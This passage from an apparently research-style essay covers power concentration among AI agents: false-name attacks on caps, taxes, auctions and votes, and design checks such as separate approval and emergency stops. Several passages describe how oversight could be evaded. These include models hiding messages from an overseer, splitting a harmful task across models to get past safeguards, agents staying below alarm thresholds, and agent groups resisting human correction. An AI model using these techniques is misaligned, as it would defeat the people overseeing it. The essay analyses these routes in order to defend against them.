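This is good evidence that delegation can slightly improve a group's answers, at least with a small model that often gives different answers to the same question. But it is weak evidence about how agents would delegate, because the voters were batches of answers and a formula decided every delegation.

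Agents that vote for one of themselves may not choose based on competence. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes transcripts of such votes among language-model agents that can see each other's model family. One agent switches its support to another GPT agent and urges a third to join them "to present a unified Gpt front". Another agent presents itself as a neutral choice because it belongs to neither of the two rival families. The transcripts don't show how common such appeals are. If they often succeed, the family with the most agents could get the most votes even if it isn't the most competent.

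*Toward Web 4.0* warns that a single capable agent could also accumulate delegations from many users. Each user might have good reason to trust that agent, but if thousands delegate to it, they recreate the star network, with that agent at the center.

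## Do caps and taxes still work when an agent can copy itself?

A cap on delegated votes fails if a delegate can register under several names, and most other rules that limit large agents have the same weakness. They apply to each name separately, and an AI agent can easily get more names because its principal can start another copy with the same model, instructions and memory, and register it as a new participant. In a false-name attack, or Sybil attack, one participant poses as several to gain more than its due.

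Copying is a problem for caps and taxes mainly in open markets, networks and votes, where anyone can bring agents. It hardly arises when one company runs the whole system, because the company starts every agent and knows which ones are copies.

### Why only proportional rules are safe

Suppose a rule gives each name an influence of f(w), where w is the name's stake, such as its money or computing power. Influence is never negative, and a name with no stake has no influence, so f(0) = 0.

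An agent with a stake of a + b can keep it under one name or split it between two. Splitting never benefits the agent if f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b) for all stakes a and b. Two agents can also merge their stakes under one name, which never benefits them if f(a + b) ≤ f(a) + f(b) for all stakes. If neither splitting nor merging ever helps, then f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

Only a proportional rule satisfies this equation. Ten stakes of 1 must have as much influence as one stake of 10, so f(10) = 10f(1), and by the same argument f(1/10) = f(1)/10. The same holds for every fraction. The equation also means that influence can't fall as the stake grows, so the rule must be proportional for stakes between fractions too. The rule is therefore f(w) = cw, with the same constant c for everyone. An agent with 30% of the total stake has 30% of the influence, so influence is exactly as concentrated as stakes are.

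The condition on splitting alone prevents a designer from making influence less concentrated than stake. If agents can never gain influence by splitting, an agent with n times the stake of another must have at least n times the influence. The condition on merging only excludes rules that give large agents more than proportional influence, such as squaring the stake.

A square-root rule shows what goes wrong. Suppose one large agent has a stake of 100, and 100 small agents have a stake of 1 each. The small agents each use one name, and the large one divides its stake equally among its names:

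| Names the large agent uses | Its influence | Its share of all influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

The large agent holds half of all stakes. The rule is supposed to reduce its influence to 9%, but by splitting its stake among enough names, the agent gets far more than half. A minimum stake of 1 per name would limit it to 50%, the same share a proportional rule would give it. A cap is just as easy to evade. If each name's influence is capped at 10, the agent can get 100 by using ten names.

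Charging everyone the same fee per name doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a unit of influence is worth $1. Splitting the stake of 100 between two names raises the agent's influence from 10 to 14.14, so the fee must be at least $4.14 to deter it. A small agent whose influence is worth only $1 would leave rather than pay that, as would every other agent with a stake below about 17. To stop the large agent without driving out the small ones, a second name has to cost more than the first.

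### What happened in open blockchains

Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, call this difference a Sybil cost. They studied systems such as Bitcoin, where anyone can run a computer, or node, that helps maintain the shared record of payments. Nodes earn rewards that depend on their computing power or currency holdings, and participants can reinvest the rewards to gain more power.

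With a suitable Sybil cost, the nodes in these systems could become equal in power. If rewards follow the square root of power, a node with 100 times the power of another earns only ten times as much, so the smaller node grows ten times faster in percentage terms and eventually catches up.

Kwon and colleagues proved that, without a Sybil cost, only proportional rewards make both splitting and merging pointless. Their result is more general than the derivation above because it lets rewards depend on the total power in the system. They also considered lowering everyone's reward as the number of nodes rises. This can discourage splitting, but participants then earn more by pooling their power in fewer nodes.

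Under proportional rewards, large and small participants grow at the same average rate, so only luck can close the gap between them. In one calculation, a participant that starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest one's power has less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching up, even with unlimited time. Real gaps can be larger. In one Bitcoin mining pool, the miner at the 15th percentile had less than a 69,000th of the largest miner's computing power.

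The theorem shows that a reward formula can't replace knowing who is behind each node. But it is about reaching near-equality, and it assumes that everyone maximises their rewards. It does not rule out every limit on large participants, and looser goals are easier to reach.

### Why a system can't simply check

Douceur explained in *The Sybil Attack* why it is hard to tell whether several names belong to one participant. Without a trusted authority to vouch for participants, a system can only give each name a task that one participant couldn't do for many names at once, such as solving a difficult puzzle within a time limit. A participant with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as 1,000 members.

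The system also has to test all the names at the same time. Otherwise, a single participant can reuse the same computer to pass the test under any number of names. Attackers can also exploit a rule that lets members vouch for newcomers. If newcomers need ten members to vouch for them, for example, an attacker that gets ten names accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

A system that gives one vote per solved puzzle at best distributes votes in proportion to computing power, so it preserves whatever concentration of computing power already exists.

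Douceur concludes that large systems need an authority to certify identities, and that many already rely on one without acknowledging it. For example, a system that identifies members by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate them. A rule meant to spread influence among agents therefore needs a central body to establish who the agents are.

### An auction that gives its goods away

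Mechanism design, the study of rules that produce a wanted outcome when participants pursue their own goals, long assumed that the number of participants was known. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which can sell several different items at once, relies heavily on this assumption. Bidders state what each item and each combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner then pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the value they could have had without it minus the value they get with it.

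If everyone uses one name, honest bidding is always the best strategy, because a bid affects what the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays for it. If a bidder can use two names, honest bidding is no longer always best.

Suppose the auctioneer is selling a block of computing time and a dataset. A rival bids 10 for the two together and nothing for either alone. Another agent values the pair at 8, so it would lose with an honest bid. Instead it bids 10 for the computing time under one name and 10 for the dataset under another. The two bids total 20, so the agent wins both items.

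Without the first name, the other bidders could have got a value of 10, either from the rival taking both items or from the second name taking the dataset. With the first name, they still get 10, because the second name gets the dataset. The first name therefore appears to take nothing from the others, so it pays nothing. The same is true of the second. The agent gets both items for free, while the rival that valued them more gets nothing and neither does the seller. If the agent had bid 20 for the pair under one name, it would have paid 10.

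The trick is risky, because the agent has to guess the rival's bid. If the rival had bid 15, each name would have paid 5, and the agent would have spent 10 on items worth 8 to it. But an agent doesn't always have to exaggerate its values. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a bidder that values two items at 7 each and faces a rival's bid of 12 for the pair. If it bids its true values, it pays 12 under one name but only 10 under two.

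### Why a better auction cannot fix it

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of items can both be immune to false names and always give the items to those who value them most. To see why, suppose such an auction exists and a rival values two items at 12 together and nothing separately.

If two other agents each value a different one of the items at 10, they should win, but the auction can charge each of them only about 2. Either agent would still have won if it had valued its item at just over 2 while the other valued its own at 10, and it would then have refused to pay more than that lower value. If the auction charged a higher price to an agent that values its item at 10, the agent would understate its value.

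Now suppose a single agent values each item at 10. It could pose as the two agents above, so the auction can't charge it more than about 4 in total. This gives an agent that values each item at only 3 a reason to lie. The rival should win, since 12 is more than 6, but if the agent claims to value each item at 10, it gets both for about 4 and gains about 2. An auction that resists false names and always picks the right winner is therefore vulnerable to agents that lie about how much they value the items.

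A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction resists bids made under false names when the items are substitutes, such as identical blocks of computing time, each worth no more to a bidder than the one before. It is vulnerable when items are worth more together than separately, such as a dataset and the computing time to process it.

Some auctions resist false names in every case, but they can waste much of the value. The simplest sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. If ten agents each want a different one of ten items, and all value their item the same, nine get nothing and the auction achieves a tenth of the possible value.

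*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a better version that gives the winner only the items it needs and offers the rest to the next bidders. A bidder who buys two items under one name pays only the higher of their separate prices, but would have to pay both prices if it used two names. In one example, a bidder pays $70 for two items under one name and would pay $120 under two.

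Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014), in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions*, cite a proof that, under a technical condition, every auction in which bidders can't gain by using false names in some cases achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the maximum possible value, where m is the number of items. For 19 items, that is 10%.

Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta argue that sellers should often keep the VCG auction and tolerate some bidding under false names. Suppose owning other items never makes an item more than α times as valuable to a bidder. If no bidder risks paying more than their items are worth, and none can gain by changing their bids, VCG still achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the maximum total value. For example, if α is 2, it achieves at least a third of that value, regardless of the number of items.

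This is a good argument if the goal is total value, but the guarantee doesn't limit how unevenly the items are distributed. An auction could meet it even if one agent won everything under a hundred names. The guarantee also fails for the computing time and the dataset, because the rival has no use for either alone, so no α is large enough.

### Voting without knowing who votes

Votes are even harder to protect, because an agent usually pays nothing to cast extra ones. If there are two options and agents can create as many names as they like, the best rule that resists false names chooses an option when every vote is for it and otherwise flips a coin. An option that gets 100 votes against 1 therefore wins only half the time. Conitzer proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that, with more options, a rule that resists false names and treats all options alike can do little better than draw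 two options at random and apply the two-option rule to them.

Voting rules can work better if extra names cost something. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) describes a rule that makes the result partly random, so that no single extra vote is worth buying. Suppose an extra name costs a voter 1% of what winning is worth to them. A tie gives each of the two options a 50% chance, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leader's chance, until a lead of 50 votes makes victory certain. The lead in a large electorate is usually bigger than that, so the rule almost always agrees with the majority.

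Agents may not meet this condition, because their names can be very cheap compared with the value of winning. If a new name costs one cent and winning is worth $1,000, each vote of lead can add only a thousandth of a percentage point to an option's chance of winning. An option that leads by 100 votes to 1 would win 50.1% of the time, and it would need a lead of 50,000 votes to be certain of winning.

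Voters can also form coalitions to share the cost of an extra name that benefits them all. Agents that can pay each other automatically could easily arrange this. Wagman and Conitzer found the best voting rule that also resists such coalitions. In a very large electorate where each option has at least a third of the support and a name costs 1% of the value of winning, that rule picks the less popular option at least 49% of the time.

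Checking some identities is more promising than raising the price of names. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* shows that a system often doesn't need to check everyone. If option A leads by 60 votes to 40, the organiser asks 41 of A's voters to prove that they are different participants. If they all do, A wins, because B can't have more than 40 genuine votes. An agent that cast several of those 41 votes can verify only one, so the organiser deletes the others and starts again with the remaining votes. This reduces the number of checks from 100 to 41, but it still requires a form of proof that one participant can't produce twice.

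Conitzer and Yokoo also suggest examining the links between accounts. An agent can link its false accounts to each other, but other users should refuse to link to accounts they don't know. The organiser could then exclude any cluster that connects to trusted accounts only through one or two other accounts. This works only if users are careful about which accounts they link to.

### A wealth tax among traders

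Redistribution seems to get around these results, since a designer can tax what large agents own instead of limiting how they use it. A useful test is the yard-sale model, in which one agent ends up with all the wealth if there is no tax. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) describes a version in which every agent regularly pays the same fraction of its wealth and receives an equal share of the proceeds, and the richer partner in each trade has a better than even chance of winning.

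*Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015) compares the strength of redistribution with the strength of the rich partner's advantage, both measured relative to the pace of trading. It finds that if redistribution is at least as strong as the advantage, no agent holds a lasting share of all wealth in a very large population. If the advantage is stronger, one agent does, while the others keep an ordinary unequal distribution among themselves.

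The richest agent's share of wealth settles where its gains equal its losses. If it holds a fraction s, its advantage earns it about ζs(1 − s), because it can win only what others own. It pays τs in tax, and its equal share of the proceeds is negligible in a large population. Gains equal losses when s = 1 − τ/ζ. The richest agent therefore ends up with 20% of all wealth if its advantage is 25% stronger than redistribution, and with 50% if its advantage is twice as strong.

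A tax rate that works now may later be too low. In Anthropic's office market, agents running on a stronger model got better prices. If wealthy agents can buy better models and win more from each trade, every improvement in those models could push their advantage, ζ, above the tax rate, τ.

The type of tax also matters. *The Effects of Taxes on Wealth Inequality in Artificial Chemistry Models* (Banzhaf, 2020) simulated 1,000 agents that started with equal wealth and traded under a rule like the yard-sale model's. The simulation returned all tax revenue to the agents. With a progressive income tax that rose to 75%, the richest 1% ended up with about 10% of the wealth and the poorer half with about 8%. With a 30% wealth tax, collected a tenth as often, the richest 1% held about 2.5%, and the distribution stabilised.

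Banzhaf argues that a rich agent's income is tiny compared with its wealth because the poorer partner's money limits each trade. An income tax therefore becomes weaker as inequality grows. He estimates that a 1% wealth tax did about as much as a 60% income tax. The exact rates mean little outside the model, because its agents don't produce anything or try to avoid tax.

### Taxes that learn, and agents that learn to avoid them

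The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020, did include production and avoidance. Its agents gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for income. They differed in skill and learned by trial and error how to earn more for less effort. A second learning system, the planner, set the income tax rate for each bracket and returned the revenue to the agents in equal shares. The planner's objective was to maximise total income multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient.

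The planner's taxes scored 16% higher on this goal than the next best system, a well-known formula from tax economics. Compared with no tax, equality was 47% higher and total income 11% lower, so their product was about 31% higher. These figures come from a small artificial economy and depend on the chosen goal, which treats doubling equality as enough to offset halving total income.

Language-model agents have since filled both roles. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues gave up to 100 worker agents personas based on US census data and let them choose how much to work, while another language model proposed the tax brackets. The resulting taxes produced higher overall welfare than taxes set by the same economic formula.

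The agents in the AI Economist learned to avoid some tax by moving income between tax years, without being taught to. Neither simulation let an agent open a second account, so they don't show whether agents would also split across accounts. A good test would let agents open accounts for a set fee and vary the fee. But an agent doesn't have to discover splitting on its own, because its principal can launch more copies.

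The incentive would be strong. Take a population of 100 agents, in which one has $5,050 and the others have $50 each. A 10% wealth tax raises $1,000 and pays $10 to every name. The rich agent pays $505 and gets $10 back. The table shows what happens if it registers more names:

| Names the rich agent uses | Payment per name | Rich agent's net result | Each other agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
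| 1 | $10 | −$495 | +$5 |
| 101 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 901 | $1 | +$396 | −$4 |

A flat tax takes the same total however an agent divides its money among names, but the agent gains from the equal payments because each name receives one. With enough names, the tax moves money from the poor to the rich. Without the equal payments, a flat tax would take the same fraction from everyone and leave their shares unchanged. A progressive tax is easier to avoid. If only holdings above $100 are taxed, at 20%, an agent with $1,000 pays $180 under one name, but nothing if it splits the money equally among ten.

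### What a name would have to prove

To prevent this, an identity system has to tie each name to one agent, one principal or one unit of computing power. The choice determines which kind of concentration the rules can limit.

One name per agent is the weakest choice, because what counts as one agent is unclear. Two copies that start with the same memory may have separate conversations and reach different conclusions within an hour. Even if designers agreed on a definition, a principal could run as many genuine agents as it could afford. If every agent on Moltbook had had one vote, the agents linked to its founder's account would have had more than 2,000 votes.

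Allowing one identity per unit of computing power requires the least trust, because a system can verify an agent's computing power with computational puzzles. But it gives the most influence to whoever owns the most hardware.

One name per principal is the only option of the three that would let a cap or a tax work as intended. In their 2025 plan for agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agents the same starting budget to bid for shared resources, and they recognise that false identities could drain such a scheme. Their main defence is proof of personhood, a credential showing that each account belongs to a different person. One existing system infers this from a network of people who have verified each other, and another scans people's irises. An agent's controller would have to show the credential to receive a starting budget or a basic income.

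Two other tools in the plan solve different problems. A decentralised identifier lets an agent prove that it controls a particular cryptographic key. The simplest kind needs no registration, so an agent can make as many as it wants, just as the agents on the OpenAI message board could have signed with several keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the agent, for instance that it has completed 50 sales. Credentials can make a new identifier less useful, because it starts without a record, but they don't show that two identifiers have different owners.

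Proof of personhood also leaves large gaps. Many agents work for companies, which iris scans cannot verify and which can set up subsidiaries. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may represent groups or organisations, but a credential for individual humans does not establish how many names a group or organisation should get. People could also rent out their credentials. If 1,000 people each rented theirs to the same company, every credential would be genuine and the company would still have 1,000 names. Detecting this would require evidence of who pays for and instructs the agents, which many users would have good reason to keep private.

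Whoever issues the credentials also gains influence, because they can create votes and budgets by issuing new credentials and exclude rivals by revoking theirs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest supporting several competing proof-of-personhood systems, which would reduce dependence on any single issuer. But unless issuers can check for duplicates across systems, a person could collect one credential from each.

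## What checks could designers build in, and are they worth their cost?

Researchers at Google DeepMind published two plans in late 2025 that would limit how much a few agents can accumulate. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues predict that agents will trade directly in the human economy unless many parties act together to prevent it. They prefer a partly separate economy, perhaps with its own currency, so that people can control what passes between the two. This could contain a crisis like the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading probably set off a sudden market collapse, but it would not stop one agent from dominating the separate economy.

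One proposed check is an auction in which agents bid with equal budgets. The result is fair by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover budget to their own. Suppose two agents have 100 credits each. One buys computing time for 60 and keeps 40, and the other buys a dataset for 70 and keeps 30. The auction passes the test if neither agent's user wants to swap.

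Agents can still have very unequal influence after an auction that passes. An agent that gets twice as much done in an hour of computing time will pull ahead, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may also bid better. People without agents have no say unless someone adds another mechanism for them. Equal budgets don't stay equal, as the yard-sale model shows, so the organisers would have to keep renewing them. If unspent credits expired at each renewal, agents couldn't stockpile credits, but they could keep the data, customers and reputation they had gained.

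*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different danger, that many limited agents with complementary skills might together match a person's general ability. People might not notice, because most safety methods deal with one AI system at a time. The paper proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

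Several of the measures target concentration directly. Monitoring software would track who holds computing power and look for tightly connected groups that might be turning into a lasting core. If one group began to monopolise a resource, automatic circuit breakers would raise its costs or slow its requests, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. Regulators could also tax any agent, coordinator, owner or whole collective that accumulates too much power or computing.

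Neither paper tests its plan in an experiment. *Distributional AGI Safety* says many of its measures are not fully developed, and *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for pilots, for example with agents that manage a university campus's energy grid. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, and researchers have tested wealth taxes in simulations, but other parts of the plans don't exist yet. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. They also found no reputation system in use that both resists the use of false names and corrects for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism.

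### Budget limits

A budget limit restricts the resources that an agent can turn into influence. Equal budgets would have removed the founder's reason for choosing its successor on the OpenAI message board, but they would probably not have prevented JAN183411 from rising through a discovery. The best experimental evidence for limits comes from the shared-pool game, where groups lasted longer when the powerful agent faced the same limit as everyone else.

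Limiting each agent's computing time can greatly reduce a group's output if agents differ in ability. Suppose ten agents share 100 hours of computing time, and one of them solves three problems an hour while the others solve one each. If the best agent gets all the time, the group solves 300 problems. With a limit of 40 hours per agent it solves 180, and with equal shares 120. The loss is smaller if each extra hour given to an agent adds less than the one before, or if the work has to happen in parallel.

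Enforcing a limit also requires someone to track what each agent holds. Reid and colleagues suggest taxes, ceilings or resets for anything a few agents have captured, and expect these measures to work best on things the platform already records, such as reputation scores. Prices and informal norms would be much harder to correct. Any limit per agent also fails if a principal can run more copies of an agent.

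### Rotating coordinators

If agents take turns as coordinator, none of them has long to entrench itself. But rotation does not reduce the average time that an untrustworthy agent spends in charge. Suppose one of ten agents is untrustworthy. If the designers pick a permanent coordinator at random, there is a 10% chance that this agent is always in charge. If all ten take equal turns, it is certain to be in charge 10% of the time.

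Whether rotation helps depends on how quickly a coordinator can do serious damage. If it needs several terms to make other agents dependent on it, rotation prevents the damage. If a single turn is enough, as it was for the kings who emptied the shared pool, rotation raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 100%. Rotation is therefore safe only with a limit on what a coordinator can do in one term. If all ten agents are copies of the same model, they probably share the same faults, and rotation changes little.

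Each handover can also lose information. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions from an article's text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer less than 60%. Handovers between coordinators should lose less, because coordinators would not change the style of their notes on purpose and newer models are more careful. The losses would be smaller still if each new coordinator could read the original records.

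The message board stayed active when the successor lost most of its lead, but the coordinators who took over could read the same messages. A team would have more trouble replacing a coordinator that kept its notes private.

### Separating proposal, approval and execution

An agent with authority is less dangerous if it cannot both approve and carry out its own plans. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a design for company systems in which agents propose actions and a separate program, the policy engine, decides whether to allow them. The engine applies fixed rules, so the same request always gets the same answer, and an agent would have to compromise two different people's identities to change the rules. This check can fail if an agent gives the engine false information. For example, if every payment above $1,000 needs a person's approval and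 an agent reports a $5,000 invoice as $900, the engine will allow the payment without that approval.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to agents with many different owners. The agents vote on rules for their joint work and turn them into smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run exactly as written. Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts. People judge disputes and can penalise an agent's owner. The agents decide what work the group does, but people set the rules for evaluating the agents, such as how quickly reputation changes and how much money an agent must put at risk.

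Ruan and Zhang, who designed the system, state in advance what would count as success in a test with 50 to 1,000 agents. They predict that governance will delay more than 8% of the early rounds but less than 3% of the last ones, and that its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks once a group has between 20 and 50 agents. Because these are predictions, they are better evidence of the drawbacks the designers would accept than of the actual ones. The planned test of collusion is also easy to pass, because it uses a bloc of five agents that all submit the same ranking of proposals. Ruan and Zhang admit that a smaller bloc, or one that coordinates only on important votes, might never be caught.

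A separate approver helps more when it makes different mistakes from the proposer. If 5% of proposals are harmful and the approver catches 80% of those, 1% of all proposals are harmful and still get through. If shared blind spots cut the catch rate to 40%, that figure rises to 3%. The approver also has to see the whole plan. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which single models produced deliberately vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but researchers succeeded 43% of the time when they split the job between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. The capable model accepted the parts that looked harmless, and an approver that sees one part at a time could make the same mistake.

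### Random exposure

A platform can weaken the advantage of being popular by sending some requests, or some readers, to agents chosen at random. In the model of reinforced choice, how much this helps depends on the exponent β. Suppose two helpers compete and β is 2. Without random assignment, one of them eventually gets every request. If the platform assigns 10% of requests at random, the leader still ends up with about 95%. The shares even out only if at least half of the requests are random. If β is 1, any amount of randomness eventually evens out the shares, but when 10% of requests are random, the total number of requests has to grow about 1,000-fold to halve the gap.

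Dividing work equally between helpers does not by itself improve the average result. Suppose one helper succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, and agents choose between them only by past popularity. If early luck gave the better helper all the work, an equal split lowers the success rate from 90% to 75%. If early luck favored the worse helper, an equal split raises the rate from 60% to 75%. When both cases are equally likely, the average success rate is 75% with or without the equal split.

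The random requests are more valuable as a test of which helper is better. If 10% of 1,000 requests are random, each helper gets about 50 that do not depend on its popularity. That is enough to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 60% with high confidence, and the platform can then send most of the other requests to the better helper. The test sends only about 5% of all requests to the worse helper, compared with half under equal shares. It works only if the platform can tell success from failure, which is easy for a delivery and hard for advice.

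In the song experiment, hiding the popularity counts from agents removed all of the added inequality. Leaving the counts visible but showing the songs in random order instead of by popularity removed about a quarter of it among non-reasoning models and a third among reasoning models. Popularity can carry useful information, though. In the networks that Zhang and Krishnamurthy studied, accuracy fell when the more reliable agents lost some of their reach.

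Random exposure also rewards false names. A principal with 100 of the 1,000 names on a platform gets a tenth of all random requests.

### Alarms on concentration

An alarm shows people where to look, for example when one agent handles more than 20% of the assignments, but it does not limit anyone's influence. The measurement takes little extra work if a platform already records the data, and Mukherjee and colleagues calculated shares and betweenness for Moltbook from outside the platform.

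Tomašev and colleagues warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that an agent can avoid a fixed threshold by staying just below it. Suppose one principal does 60% of the work and 40 others do 1% each. The effective number is 2.7. If that principal splits its work equally among four agents, each does 15%, the effective number by agent rises to 10.6, and the alarm doesn't go off. This worry is realistic, since security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million Moltbook agents, or about 90 agents per person.

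Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the measures and keeping the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do. But frequent false alarms would make the system easy to ignore. An hourly check that is wrong 1% of the time produces about 88 false alarms a year.

Designers can also set an alarm for concentrated links or money much more easily than for concentrated authority. Even with private transcripts, METR could only roughly estimate one agent's share of the assignments. On the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, no platform stands between the agents, so nobody can measure concentration across the whole population.

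### Coordinators only people can appoint

Designers could let workers accept assignments only from an agent that carries a person's signed permission. Unlike the signatures on the message board, this would prove that the sender had the right to give orders. The permission could expire quickly, for example after an hour. If a person then declined to renew it, the coordinator could give valid orders for at most another hour, even if some workers were never told. Reid and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as the usual solution when credentials are hard to cancel, but note that they suit long-running agents badly.

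*AgentCity* similarly reserves some central roles for four built-in "clerk" agents, which register members, run debates, inspect the process and translate decisions into code. The clerks cannot vote or own a stake. But Ruan and Zhang assume in their security analysis that the clerks are trustworthy, so they don't examine what happens if one isn't.

The main drawback is delay. If people had to approve every change of coordinator, they could easily hold up a legitimate project that moved as fast as the message board.

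The check also covers only formal orders, but agents can follow advice, copy a plan or respond to the same news. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have joined without being ordered to, so a ban on unauthorised assignments might not have stopped them.

### The case for building checks in

Hammond and colleagues warn that AI systems may prefer to deal with other AI systems, because those are faster, cheaper or more compatible, and that this could give some of them a more central role than anyone intended. Reid and colleagues describe how such a role can sustain itself when agents with a good reputation attract more work, and so more ratings, whatever the quality of the work. The worst case in *Distributional AGI Safety* is a group that gains enough resources to resist people's attempts to correct it.

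Another argument for building in checks early comes from Reid and colleagues, who expect shared identity systems, circuit breakers and large-scale monitoring to be cheaper to build while agent societies are still forming, and perhaps impossible to add later. This is plausible because agents that have become powerful under the old rules would have a reason to oppose new ones and the means to do so.

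There is little direct evidence that such entrenchment is common. The successor on the message board lost most of its lead within days, and trading slightly reduced inequality in Pokhara. But giving up a little output for a check can be worthwhile even if the loss it guards against is unlikely. A check that reduces a group's output by 2% breaks even if it prevents the loss of one year's output every 50 years. Some checks may also improve results. When Venkatesh and Cui made teams merge their work at the right moment, success rates rose and the top agents' share of effort fell.

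Agents may also cooperate better if they can penalize those who break the rules. Ruan and Zhang cite Elinor Ostrom's experiments with people who shared a common resource. Groups that could not communicate achieved 37% of the possible benefit, while groups that could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties achieved 97% to 100%. In a replication, five language-model agents reached full efficiency when they made agreements with penalties, but failed when they could only talk. The peasants in the shared-pool game could neither talk nor impose penalties. These experiments support giving ordinary members some power over a leader, though they did not measure concentration of influence.

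Ruan and Zhang worry less about one agent dominating the others than about agents together controlling planning, execution and evaluation while no person can inspect how they do it. By that standard, a society of equal agents could still be a monopoly. They propose making every agent answer to its owner, on the theory that a group will serve people if most owners are reasonable and each agent serves its owner. Hammond and colleagues disagree, arguing that even capable agents that faithfully serve their principals, and have very similar goals, can produce disastrous results together. If they are right, accountability for each agent is not enough, and designers also need checks on the group.

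### What about efficiency?

Specialisation is a strong reason to tolerate some concentration. Tomašev and colleagues themselves expect a market to reward agents for finding a niche, and consider this one of its main advantages. A rule that gave every agent the same amount of work would remove that advantage, as in the example with 100 hours of computing time.

But an agent can do most of one kind of work without having authority over anything else. The agent that solves three problems an hour could get most of the problems while others set the budget and check its answers. Random tests would also show when it was no longer the best. The objection is therefore strong against equal shares and tight limits but very weak against separate approval.

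Designers also cannot assume that a central planner will be more efficient. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a model of traffic control in which a planner that directs most of the vehicles cannot both satisfy the individual participants and withstand competition. Decentralised competition produces the best overall result in that model, though it is a single model of one problem.

### Is a centre easier to watch?

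An appointed coordinator with complete records is easier to oversee than a group of peers, so dispersing its authority could make oversight harder. But Tomašev and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful AI, because people can regulate what agents exchange but cannot easily inspect what happens inside a model.

That advantage depends on people being able to read the exchanges. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which researchers told language models to hide messages in ordinary text. GPT-4 got its messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The test doesn't measure how often agents would hide messages unprompted, but it shows that an overseer who can read every exchange can still miss hidden messages.

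The best reply to the objection is that designers can keep the coordinator and restrict what it can do. Requiring separate approval and making permissions expire both leave a visible centre in place and add to the records. Rotation and dispersal leave no such centre, which is a good reason to avoid them in a team that already has a well-monitored coordinator.

### Is dispersal among copies hollow?

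Dividing authority equally among eight agents may achieve very little if they are all copies of one model or all belong to one company. Hammond and colleagues point out that a few companies' models will probably power most agents, which makes those models the most connected points in the network.

This objection is largely right. Rules that count agents cannot limit the power of an owner, and copies don't provide independent judgement. Dividing authority among copies does protect against faults that affect only one of them, such as a corrupted memory, a stolen password or a misleading web page. If the affected copy can propose a payment but not approve it, the damage may stop at the proposal.

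A fault in one agent can spread to many others. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, with the number of steps growing only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled each round, 20 rounds would be enough to reach a million. Designers who rely on copies of one model to check each other therefore have to restrict what the copies can pass on. Using different models also helps, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

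### Could the checks keep people out too?

Checks that prevent any agent from taking over a society may also prevent people from correcting it. If a rule change needs the consent of most agents, they could mistake an urgent instruction from a person for an attempted takeover and block it.

Some of the proposed technology makes it harder for outsiders to intervene. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving long-lived, valuable agents a type of digital identity designed to resist censorship. This design prevents rivals from cancelling an agent's identity, but it also prevents regulators from doing so. Regulators could still revoke the agent's credentials, but this works only if other agents check them. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang count it as a strength that outsiders cannot override the contracts agents create, although a panel of people can freeze operations and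 amend the basic rules.

Designers can avoid much of the problem by treating people and agents differently. Limits on what agents can do to one another need not apply to an emergency stop that only people control. The stop has to reach every task that an agent has handed to others, so the system must track those tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. Permissions that expire unless a person renews them are safer than ones that last until someone cancels them, because an agent loses its permission if nobody acts. People would also need to test the stop regularly while the agents are working.

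This reply is much weaker when a society spans several platforms. Reid and colleagues find that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across shared systems. It is also unclear whether an operator that did stop everyone's agents would have legal protection. The objection stands there until the operators agree on a joint procedure.

### Who controls the enforcer?

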